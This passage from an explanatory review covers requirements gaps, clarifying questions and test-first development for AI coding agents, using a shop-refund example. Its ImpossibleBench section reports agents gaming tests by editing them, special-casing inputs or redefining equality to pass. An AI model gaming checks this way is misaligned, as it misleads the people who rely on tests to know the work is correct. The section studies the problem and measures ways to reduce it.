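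Teams of three read requirements for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant. In both groups of participants, reviewers given scenarios found a larger share of the faults than the others, and reviewers given checklists did no better than those given neither. Team meetings brought no net gain, because the new faults found there only offset those that someone had found alone and then failed to report. A team could avoid losing those faults by combining everyone's written lists.

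Giving each reviewer a different scenario probably helps because the reviewers then miss different faults, as readers and testers did in Littlewood and colleagues' railway experiment. In 1992, Schneider, Martin and Tsai tried the more expensive approach of having several teams independently inspect the same requirements document and pool their results. A single team found a minority of the planted faults, while the teams together found many more.

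Porter and Votta measured detection against faults they had found in the documents, 42 in one and 26 in the other, rather than faults they had planted. This makes the faults realistic, but a wish the customer never expressed could count only if a reader could infer from the document that something was missing. The shop owner's 30-day figure would not have counted. Real miss rates for unwritten wishes are therefore likely to be higher than the rates measured in inspection experiments.

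Hall gives figures for a whole project whose developers used formal specification and recorded the stage at which they removed each fault. They traced 137 faults to the specification. The last column shows what share of the remaining faults each stage removed.

| Stage | Specification faults removed | Share of those still present |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 57 | 42% |
| Detailed design | 14 | 18% |
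| Coding | 38 | 58% |
| Developers' tests | 23 | 82% |
| Customer's tests | 4 | 80% |
| Use | 1 | |

Of these faults, 58% remained after the first stage following specification, 48% after the second, and 20% by the end of coding. These shares understate how many faults remained, since the total excludes any that nobody ever found. On the other hand, the chart counts none as removed during specification itself, so it probably omits mistakes that the writers corrected as they worked. The figures also come from only one project, whose developers were unusually careful.

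People who write a specification leave things out, and people who inspect it overlook some of the gaps. Suppose the shop owner's draft contains ten faults and a colleague catches 42% of them, the share that Hall's project removed at the architecture stage. The agent's instructions would still contain about six.

Those six are harder to catch later than an ordinary mistake in the code. If the automatic tests and the human reviewer both check the program against the written rules, code that follows a wrong rule will pass. An extra hour spent comparing the code with those rules would find none of the six, but the owner might find some by spending an hour trying out the finished feature, because they can compare it with what they wanted.

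Later stages in Hall's project caught nearly all of the specification faults that the first stage missed. Many were found before testing began, with 38 coming to light during coding, when programmers had to turn each statement into something that works. Human programmers therefore check the specification as they code, even though nobody assigns them to. An agent that fills a gap with an assumption and carries on, as Wang and colleagues describe, removes this check. Even if the specification stage misses the same share of faults, more could then go undetected than with human teams, unless the agent asks about the gaps it meets or a person looks for them first.

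## Written specifications and clarifying questions for AI agents

Agents tend to fill gaps in their instructions with assumptions, as in the refund example. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) notes that the resulting software can look plausible even when the specification is flawed or incomplete.

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) surveyed 137 practitioners, and 59.1% said AI struggled to build what was required when requirements were ambiguous. Fewer said the same of complex business logic (53.3%) or large systems (43.1%). People can reduce ambiguity by writing more down before the agent starts, or the agent can ask clarifying questions.

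### Spec-driven development

Spec-driven development is the most organised attempt to write more down. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro prescribe writing a series of documents before any code, typically a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them first added in 2025 or later (*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, 2026).

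The specification describes what to build, including user stories, acceptance criteria, unusual cases and what is out of scope. The plan sets out the design, including components, interfaces and data, and the task list breaks the work into steps. For the refund feature, the specification would state the 30-day limit, the plan would cover where the program finds the order date, and one task would be to add the check.

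Teams differ in how long they rely on the specification. According to *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026), in "spec-first" development the specification guides the first version, and the code may then drift away from it. In "spec-anchored" development, the team maintains both the specification and the code and uses tests to keep them aligned. In "spec-as-source" development, people edit only the specification and an agent generates the code from it.

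Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, also separate the description of a single change from the lasting rules that apply to every change. They argue that an agent given only that description produces code that works but doesn't fit the rest of the system. At the shop, a ban on using the live payment account for tests would belong with the lasting rules, so nobody has to remember to repeat it.

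In practice, people often review specifications less closely than this suggests. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and examined Reddit discussions and 266 active repositories. Agents drafted the specifications, while people supplied the intent and reviewed the drafts. But most of the people who used these tools rather than made them read the specifications only partially or had other agents review them. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on them. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but asking for human approval after each document doesn't guarantee that anyone has read it closely.

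An agent that drafts a specification has the same gaps in its knowledge as one that writes code. If the agent assumes that customers may return items at any time and the shop owner only skims the draft, the assumption stays in the specification and looks like a requirement. A careful reader might catch it. One of the practitioners checks whether each draft describes what he or she wants, and others said that drafting with an agent made their own intent clearer.

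Most practitioners also said that specifications made agents more reliable, although they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. One team wrote on Reddit that after months of spec-driven development it could not prove that its code had improved. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that repositories with better specifications had fewer bugs per thousand lines of code, but the correlation was weak (−0.18, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation may exist simply because careful teams write both better specifications and better code.

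### What missing information does to results

Controlled experiments give clearer evidence, because researchers can run the same task with and without a piece of information. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real reports of software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents change existing programs and tests check the result. They had a language model shorten each report to the general problem. Six models then worked from the full report, from the short one, or from the short one with the chance to question a simulated user. This user was another language model that answered only from the full report.

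All six models solved more problems when they could ask questions, with gains of up to 74% over the short report alone, and they did better still with the full report. When allowed to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. These are old models. Their instructions also said that the user was holding back details and that they should ask for them, so this part of the experiment tests whether agents can use answers, not whether they notice that they need them.

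*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on building new software. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, with no limit on how long, before building the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed all the acceptance tests on 67% of the tasks.

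Li and colleagues also varied how much information two of the weaker models could get. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed about 62% of the gap between having no answers and having the complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

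The very low scores without clarifying questions probably overstate the damage to a real client. The acceptance tests run each program through a fixed interface, and the agent learns some of the interface's details, such as the expected inputs and outputs, from the client. An agent that understood the business perfectly could still fail for using the wrong file format. A real client might open the program, see that it does the right thing, and ask for a small change.

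Agents can also fail to use the answers they get. In a separate run, Li and colleagues quizzed the agents on what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agents got wrong between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that were missing from the request but that the client later disclosed in full. Even when an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests only 86% to 91% of the time.

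### Missing goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* showed how differently agents fail when goals, context or constraints are unclear. It contains 48 tasks, each with a full description and six weakened ones. Each weakened version makes the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, if the full task is to count the lines in a file, the goal becomes ambiguous when the request asks for a suitable summary, and it is missing when the request names the file without saying what to do with it. The constraints limit what the agent may do or access, so breaking them is a conduct fault.

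Five models, each running in four harnesses, attempted every version three times. The agents could ask questions but got no answers. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average for the same model, harness and task under the full description.

| Description given to the agent | Success observed | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
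|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.5% | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A run succeeds if the agent finishes the task without breaking any constraint. On average, answers would have raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points for gaps in the goal, 8 for gaps in the context and 3 for gaps in the constraints. The observed figures for goals understate how well the agents behaved, because a run that stopped to wait for an answer counted as unfinished even when stopping was sensible.

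The estimates generously assume that every answer would restore all the missing information. They still fall far short of 76.5% because agents seldom asked questions. If agents had asked a question in every run, the method would have given the same success rate as the full description.

The result for missing constraints is the most worrying for a supervisor, because answering the agents' questions would barely have reduced the number of runs that broke one. An agent that hasn't been told about a ban has little reason to stop and ask about it. If the shop owner doesn't say that the live payment account is off limits, answering every question the agent asks may not help. This is a good reason to write permissions down in advance, even for someone who prefers to leave product details until later.

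### Do agents notice that they should ask?

Agents often don't ask for missing details. In a second experiment, *Ambig-SWE* gave agents either the full report or the short one and let them decide whether to ask questions. When told neutrally to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the short reports. When the instruction stressed that success depended on having all the details, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked needless questions on only 3% of the full reports.

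The other models were worse at distinguishing full reports from incomplete ones. Under the same strong instruction, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about nearly every report, including 93% of the full ones, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. The researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so they would have missed questions from an agent that discovered a gap later.

The short reports were also unusually easy to recognise as incomplete because they contained fewer error messages and code snippets than real vague reports. But the shop owner's request, "let customers return items and get back what they paid", reads like a complete instruction. Agents are likely to miss more of the gaps in requests like this.

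Newer models have not solved the problem. In *AM-Bench*, agents given weakened descriptions, including GPT-5.6 Sol, asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Request rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so a team may be able to get the same model to ask more questions by changing the harness. *SWE-Clar* cannot show whether today's best models notice gaps unprompted, because its instructions required agents to clarify important details.

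### Which questions are worth a person's time

More questions are not always better, since each one takes some of the supervisor's time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, define the value of a question as the difference it makes to the outcome:

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*)

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is what the agent could ask about. *Q* is the expected quality of the outcome if the agent asks about *z*, and *V* is the expected quality if it carries on without being made to ask. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the customer must arrive by could settle the choice. Asking which airline the customer prefers would reveal something about the customer but would not help the agent choose.

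The value of a question also depends on the agent. Asking is useless if the agent could have found the answer in the existing code, or if it ignores the answer it gets. At the shop, asking which currency to use would probably waste the owner's time because the program already handles payments.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which kinds of missing information do the most harm when agents repair software. They removed up to three kinds of information at a time from problem reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 cases. They used Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among several factors, to see which kinds best predicted success. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure scored 0.183, details of how to make the repair scored 0.098, and a description of the expected behaviour scored 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap,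 so this order is only suggestive.

It probably doesn't carry over to new features either. An error message helps an agent find a fault in existing code. The refund feature has no error message yet, and the owner hasn't described how it should behave.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig also trained a small model to ask questions that were both useful and answerable. The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 incomplete reports with no questions and 41.6% when given the full text. It solved 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, which averaged 5.1 per report, and 36.8% with questions from the small model, which averaged 3.0. A supervisor could get about the same benefit while answering about two fewer questions per task.

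On average, only about 37% of the questions from either model had an answer that was in the full report but missing from the short one. People who report a problem can usually copy an error message but are unlikely to know the order in which internal components run. When the researchers trained the small model without rewarding answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions at all.

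### Requirements written by the agent itself

An agent can also try to fill the gaps without asking anyone. *WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) describes an agent that searches the existing code for relevant information, writes it up as structured requirements, and then generates code and tests from them. If the code fails any test, the agent looks for a conflict, omission or ambiguity in the requirements and revises them.

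Tian compared WiseSpec with three other coding agents, of which Claude Code was the strongest, on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, WiseSpec solved 39% of tasks to Claude Code's 36% on one benchmark, 51% to 46% on another and 35% to 24% on SWE-bench Pro. With the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, WiseSpec's lead on SWE-bench Pro shrank to three points, 56% to 53%.

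Better requirements may not explain all of these gains. Where the gain was 11 points, the share of changes that could be applied to the program rose from 84% to 100%, so some of the gain may come from producing usable output more reliably. A gain of three tasks in a hundred could also be due to chance.

The method has a more basic weakness with intent faults, because it draws only on the request and the code. The agent might discover how the shop already calculates delivery charges, but neither it nor the tests it writes would reveal the unwritten 30-day limit. Whether tests can expose such a gap depends on who decides what the correct results are, which is a question for test-first development.

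### Assigning a failure to a cause

Díaz and colleagues trace poor results with agents to three connected problems. An agent given a vague request produces plausible code that nobody wanted. Agents that share the code but no specification make conflicting changes. Reviewers then cannot trust the work, because they have no statement of intent to compare it with and too much code to read line by line. To illustrate the pressure on reviewers, Díaz and colleagues cite an industry report by Faros AI in which AI tool adoption coincided with 98% more merged changes and 91% longer review times.

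The explanation is plausible and fits the shop's case well. But Díaz and colleagues built it mostly from vision papers, talks and practitioners' accounts, and they present it as a starting point for research, not a tested theory. Longer review times alone don't show that missing specifications are the cause, since reviewers would also need more time if there were more code.

Counting failures by cause is also difficult because one failure can have several causes. Either a written limit or testing a late return before launch would have prevented the refund on day 45. Either category fits, so a researcher who has to file the failure under specification or checking must choose between them, and the resulting percentages will partly reflect that choice.

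Rerunning a task with one thing changed gives a firmer answer. In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 of 100 tasks without questions and 25 with complete requirements, so complete requirements removed a net 69 failures. Questions alone removed 43. The answers to those questions supplied some of the same information as the complete requirements, so the two figures can't be added together. Better checking might also have removed some of the same failures. A supervisor needs to know how many failures each remedy would prevent, and the shares for different remedies can easily add up to more than 100%.

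### Would people supply the missing information?

All these clarification experiments remove information from complete requirements and then give some or all of it back. They are strong evidence that agents do worse without the missing information and can use it when they get it. They don't show that people would supply it if asked to write a specification. That depends on what people know, what they think to mention and how patient they are.

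The simulated users are unusually good at answering questions, and they have advantages that few real clients have. The one in *Ambig-SWE* even knew which files the agent needed to change, although it had to say so when it didn't have the information to answer a question. In *SWE-Clar*, a supervising AI agent checked each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the coding agent saw it. The client's requirements also stayed fixed throughout the conversation.

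Experiments with simulated users could overstate the benefit of clarifying questions. Suppose a request has ten gaps and the agent asks about six. A simulated user with the complete requirements closes all six. A real owner who has clear answers to only four closes four and may guess at the other two, which replaces the agent's assumptions with written requirements that are just as wrong. In this case, the experiment would overstate the benefit by half.

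In the real conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69.2% of the requirements that surfaced after the initial request did so in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. Early questions can therefore bring out many of these requirements, but roughly three in ten came up later. The timestamps don't show whether the freelancers had started building by then, or whether the clients could have named those requirements sooner if someone had asked.

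Some of them probably could not have. The practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues studied reported that their intent kept developing as they built.

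## Tests written before the code

People who can't list all their requirements may still know the right answer in a particular case. A shop owner might never mention a time limit on refunds, but would say no at once if asked to refund a mug returned on day 45. A test records this kind of answer in a form a computer can check. It runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

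In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code. InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009) lists the steps that teams at Microsoft and IBM followed. A programmer writes a few new tests, runs them to see them fail, and then writes code until they pass. After adding the new code to the rest of the program, the programmer runs every test again to check that nothing else broke. Finally, the programmer refactors the code, which means tidying it without changing what it does, and runs all the tests once more. The usual advice, according to Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), is to spend about five minutes on each cycle and ten at most.

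Seeing a test fail before the code is written shows that it can detect the missing feature. A test that expects no refund on day 45 would already pass in a program that offers no refunds, so it proves little unless another test expects a refund on day 10.

### What a test can settle

A test settles only one case, so code that sets the limit at 40 days still passes the day-45 test. To set the limit at 30, the owner needs tests for day 30 and day 31, and has to decide whether day 30 still counts. Writing tests therefore forces some decisions that "returns within a month" would leave open. But a test about dates doesn't prompt the owner to think about delivery charges. And if the owner types in the wrong expected result, the agent will build the wrong thing, and the passing test will make it look right.

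Tests of a general property need less foresight than tests of single examples. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues contrast the two in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input, and the computer generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. The shop owner could state that customers never get back more than they paid. With enough random orders, the computer would probably find the $10.02 refund without anyone thinking of a set of three mugs.

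Someone still has to know which properties the code should have. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that infers properties from existing code and its documentation, then tests them. It reported a fault in a date library because the function for Easter sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The code relied on an unstated assumption, so the library's maintainers had to explain that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar.

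### Results with human programmers

The most favourable evidence for test-driven development comes from a 2008 study in which Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues examined one team at IBM and three at Microsoft that used it. InfoQ reports that they compared each team with one that didn't use the method but worked on the same product, in the same languages and under the same higher-level manager. None of the teams knew during the work that they would be studied. Kelly reproduces the results in a blog post.

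| Team using test-driven development | Defects per thousand lines, as a share of the comparison team's |
|---|---|
| IBM, device drivers | 61% |
| Microsoft, Windows | 38% |
| Microsoft, MSN | 24% |
| Microsoft, Visual Studio | 9% |

Managers estimated that the method added 15–35% to initial development time. The teams thought that lower maintenance costs made up for this.

Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, considers this one of the stronger studies on the subject but notes that the Microsoft teams chose the method themselves. Teams that volunteer to write tests first may be more careful in other ways. The figures count only defects found before release, so they don't show how many remained after release.

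A smaller experiment had a similar result. *TDFlow* (2025) cites a 2003 study by George and Williams, who divided 24 professional engineers into two groups. The group using test-driven development passed 18% more of the functional tests and took 16% longer.

*The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity* (Rafique and Misic, 2013) combined 27 studies and found a small average gain in quality and little or no effect on productivity. The gain in quality and the loss of productivity were both much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones. Among the academic studies, quality improved more where the test-driven group put substantially more effort into testing than the other group. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from testing more, whether people write the tests before or after the code.

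Fucci and colleagues tried to separate the effect of writing tests first from the effect of the length and regularity of work cycles. They recorded how 39 professionals at two companies worked during week-long courses, producing 82 records, each of one person completing one task. For each record they measured the length of the cycles, how much that length varied, the share of cycles that began with a test, and the amount of refactoring. They measured quality as the share of their own acceptance tests that the program passed, counting only the features the person had attempted.

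Programmers who worked in shorter and steadier cycles wrote better programs. In the best-fitting model, shortening the average cycle from about 50 minutes to 8 was associated with a quality gain of about 14 percentage points. Writing tests first made no important difference. The programmers may simply have benefited from working in small steps and checking each one.

The study was observational, and all the measured habits together explained only about 12% of the differences in quality. On average, participants wrote tests first in a third of their cycles, and nobody did so in more than 87.5%.

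The experiment also had little chance to show whether writing tests first helps clarify what the software should do, because the researchers gave every participant a fixed list of detailed requirements before the work began. The result is evidence that writing tests before rather than after the code matters little for implementation faults. It doesn't show whether a shop owner who has to write down the right answer for day 31 will discover a rule they would otherwise have left unwritten.

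### Asking about the cases where programs disagree

Writing tests takes time, and people may spend it on cases that every plausible program would get right. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that looks for cases where a person's answer would make a difference.

The user first asks for a function in ordinary language. A language model then writes many candidate programs and many candidate tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* programs fail it, the test's score is

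*s* = min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

A test scores 1 when half the programs pass it and 0 when they all pass or all fail. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether it is right. It then drops the programs that conflict with the answer and picks another test. At the end, the user receives a ranked list of the remaining programs, along with the approved tests, which the user can rerun whenever the code changes.

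*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the answer is [2, 3]. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it could be [2, 2] or [2], depending on whether the user wants to keep duplicates. Suppose there are six candidate programs and three of them keep duplicates. All six pass a test on the first pair of lists, so that test scores 0. A test that expects [2, 2] for the second pair splits them three to three and scores 1. If the user rejects this test, TiCoder drops the three programs that keep duplicates.

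The user has now settled a point that the request left open, and did so by judging a result instead of reading code. The user also didn't have to think of the question. This is partly specification and partly review, since the programs already exist.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each participant did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. For each task, the researchers prepared one correct program and four containing mistakes that a language model had made. Participants had to say which program, if any, was correct.

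| What the assistant did | Correct judgments | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asked whether two tests were right, then dropped programs that disagreed | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asked for the right output for two inputs, then dropped programs that disagreed | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

People judged the code correctly about twice as often when they first accepted or rejected two tests. Those who typed the outputs themselves judged it correctly 64% of the time, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The differences in time were not significant either. Both approaches significantly reduced mental load.

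People made more mistakes when typing an answer than when judging one. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer accepted it, but half of those who supplied the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had suggested it. One wrong answer removes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions they aren't sure about.

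The experiment was small, and part of the gain came from its design. The researchers had chosen tests that each caught one or two of the wrong programs, so people who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to judge. They also told participants what the function should do, which a real user would have to decide and might not know.

In a larger trial, the researchers replaced the user with a correct program that answered every question. On 427 short Python tasks, GPT-4-32k's first choice was right 67.1% of the time without TiCoder, 81.6% after one yes-or-no answer and 83.7% after five. When the request instead included all of the benchmark's validation tests, the model was right 80.9% of the time, about the same as with TiCoder after one answer. However, TiCoder had 100 programs to choose from, while the model given the tests had one attempt, so some of TiCoder's success may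 come from the extra computation.

TiCoder can't be relied on to present a test for a mistake that all the candidates share. If none of the refund programs has a time limit, a test for day 45 gets the same result from all of them and scores 0. Comparing two independently built versions has the same weakness. The owner can make up for it by adding a few cases, but has to think of them.

In *TDFlow*, people write the tests, an agent writes code that passes them, and people then check the result. The premise is that the extra time test-driven development takes will matter less if programmers no longer write the code as well.

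### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents often write tests without asking anyone what the right answers are. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,232 test-related changes to real projects and found that AI had written 16.4% of the changes that added tests. The AI-written tests improved coverage (the share of the code that runs during testing) about as much as human tests did. But a test can run a line of code without detecting a wrong result. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes programs with deliberately inserted faults, found that agents struggle to write strong tests from a specification.

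Practitioners have recommended that agents write tests before code. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison called "use red/green TDD" a succinct way to get better results from a coding agent. TDD stands for test-driven development, and red and green refer to failing and passing tests.

In September 2026 the engineer Dan Luu published an experiment on instructions of this kind. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program for Zstd, a data compression format with a detailed public specification. Luu compared 30 conditions. One gave the agents no advice on testing, and the others added a short instruction such as "Use test-driven development", the name of a tool, or a longer set of instructions. Each condition had 160 runs, half of them at a higher effort setting. Luu measured how many finished programs passed every hidden test.

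Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests as agents given no advice, but did worse. In 67 of their 160 runs, they had at least one failing test before they wrote much of the program, which happened in none of the runs without advice. Only a few followed anything like the short cycles that the method prescribes.

A set of testing instructions popular on GitHub, which also tells agents to use test-driven development, gave a similar result. Agents given these instructions scored almost as well overall as agents given no advice. However, the 16 agents that never opened the instructions, or opened them too late to be much influenced, all produced correct programs, while those that read them early did worse. Luu acknowledges that those 16 agents may have differed from the rest in some other way.

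No condition did much better than the rest, and Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from their exact order. There is stronger evidence that the additions rarely helped, and reading what the agents had done partly explained why.

### The palindrome problem

Zstd stores some of its data as streams of bits that the program must read in the reverse of the order it wrote them. Agents often got the direction wrong. Many also wrote a test that should have caught this, but they chose an input that is the same in both directions, like ABBA rather than ABCD, so the faulty program passed.

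In one run, an agent correctly identified the direction as a risk, worked out the expected result separately and audited its code. The program still failed the hidden tests because the agent's own test used a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions.

Another part of the format splits data into four streams. Agents told to use test-driven development often tested this feature with four identical streams, which can't show whether the program has mixed them up. Counting tests doesn't reveal this weakness. Agents using Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust code, tested the feature in 89 of 160 runs, the same number as agents without advice. But their tests more often used identical streams or expected the wrong result, and their programs failed the hidden test more often.

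As with the palindrome, a refund test that returns mugs from a set of four passes despite the rounding fault because the price needs no rounding, but a test with a set of three fails. A test can expose a fault only if the correct and faulty programs give different results on its input. TiCoder searches for such inputs by comparing programs, while a person who understands the likely mistake can choose one directly.

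Luu wrote short instructions asking agents to name likely mistakes and other plausible readings of the specification before coding, then choose a check that would give different results in those cases. These instructions got the highest score of the 30 conditions, although agents ignored parts of them and one run with them produced the palindrome failure above. The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested to Luu that writing tests first makes such checks harder to choose, because people know less about which cases will be difficult before they write the code.

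### Other instructions in the experiment

Agents told to use formal tools, which check mathematical statements about a program or a model of it, mostly proved things that had little to do with their mistakes. One proof in Verus assumed that three numbers lay within certain limits and then concluded that they did. With TLA+, a language for modelling how a system behaves, 159 of 160 agents built a model, but Luu found no case where a problem in the model led to a change in the program. Other agents used automatic solvers to prove facts about a calculation and then wrote the calculation incorrectly. Kani, which checks Rust code directly, exposed a significant fault in one of 160 runs.

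Asking agents to audit their own work after writing the program didn't clearly help either. Agents did the audit in 152 runs, and in 151 of those they reported a problem and changed something. This condition produced the most correct programs at the higher effort setting but was below average at the lower one. Over both settings, it did about as well as no advice and cost more. Many agents made the same mistake in the audit that they had made in the code. In 42 runs, agents used a separate agent as auditor, and those programs did worse, perhaps because agents asked for help when they were already struggling.

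The agents underused random testing. Most of them fed the program random bytes, which it rejected as invalid before reaching any difficult code. They generated random inputs with a valid structure in only 10 of 160 runs, and half of those runs found real faults.

The experiment measured the effect of telling an agent which method to use. Nobody gave the agents tests written by a person, so the results are not evidence against having the shop owner write five examples of correct refunds. The faults were also implementation faults, because they were departures from a detailed public specification. An agent's own tests are even less useful against intent faults, because they share the code's wrong assumptions.

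Other experiments have had more success with agents that test first. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model wrote tests, then repeatedly improved both the tests and the code, and this approach consistently beat the methods it was compared with. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the agent's tests had missed a hidden fault. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), two forms of test-driven development raised the accuracy of generated web applications from 67.8% to 84.6% and 83.3% in one setup. The gains were inconsistent for the model Qwen3.5, which misread test results, made unnecessary repairs and used up its attempts before it reached the real faults.

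The agent's knowledge of the existing tests also matters. In *TDAD* (2026), an agent working on 100 tasks in existing programs caused 562 failures in tests that had previously passed. Telling it to write tests first, without saying which existing tests its change might affect, made these failures more frequent. *TDAD* addresses this with a map of which tests depend on which code, so that the agent can run the relevant ones before it submits a change. Existing tests specify what the program must keep doing, but an agent can only follow that specification if it runs the relevant tests.

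People can also put their effort into the system that produces the tests. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes working at Centaur, a chip maker with about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About a thousand machines continuously ran mostly newly generated tests, and engineers investigated the failures and improved the generators. The company wrote almost no tests by hand and didn't review code by default. By Luu's account, it shipped fewer than one significant visible fault a year and spent about 55% of its effort on testing.

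This is one person's recollection of one company that employed career testing specialists. It shows that skipping code review need not lead to poor quality if people put enough work into testing. A processor also has detailed rules for what each instruction must do. Generated tests can't supply the shop's return policy, so somebody has to state it.

### When the agent satisfies the tests and not the task

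An agent that aims to pass the tests may do so in ways nobody wanted. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a function that should return 2 had to return 3 to pass. Some versions changed one expected value, while others added a second test that contradicted the first. Agents were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so they could pass only by breaking their instructions.

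GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one altered value. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as checking for the test's input and returning the expected answer, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark deliberately made honest success impossible, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat when the tests are right. The rates still matter to someone who writes tests as a specification, because people make mistakes in tests. If the shop owner writes that returns are allowed for 30 days but a test expects a refund on day 45, it is more useful for the agent to point out the conflict than to hide it by adding an exception for that day.

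Zhong and colleagues found several ways to reduce cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under the loosest instructions, which told it to pass all the tests, and in 1% when told to stop and report flawed tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting agents stop work and call for a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

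Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance, although agents could still cheat in other ways. A supervisor could combine the two approaches by showing the agent some tests as examples and hiding others for the final check.

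### Why maintainers reject work that passes

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, tests cover only part of what people want. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, but approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary.

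After adjusting for that variation, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Their main reasons were that some changes didn't properly solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

The tests rarely failed changes that maintainers would have accepted. METR also had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a change for only one problem. Other tests can be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from a past code change may check for that particular solution and reject others that work equally well. A shop owner could make the same mistake by testing for the exact wording of a refund message when any clear wording would do.

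METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable changes. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The reviewers also couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious.

More tests written beforehand could have prevented some of the rejections, particularly where a change failed to solve the problem or broke something else. Bad style is harder to test for. Tools can enforce formatting rules, but whether a change fits the rest of a program and will be easy to alter later is usually a matter of judgment. The maintainers could make that judgment only after seeing the code.

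## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

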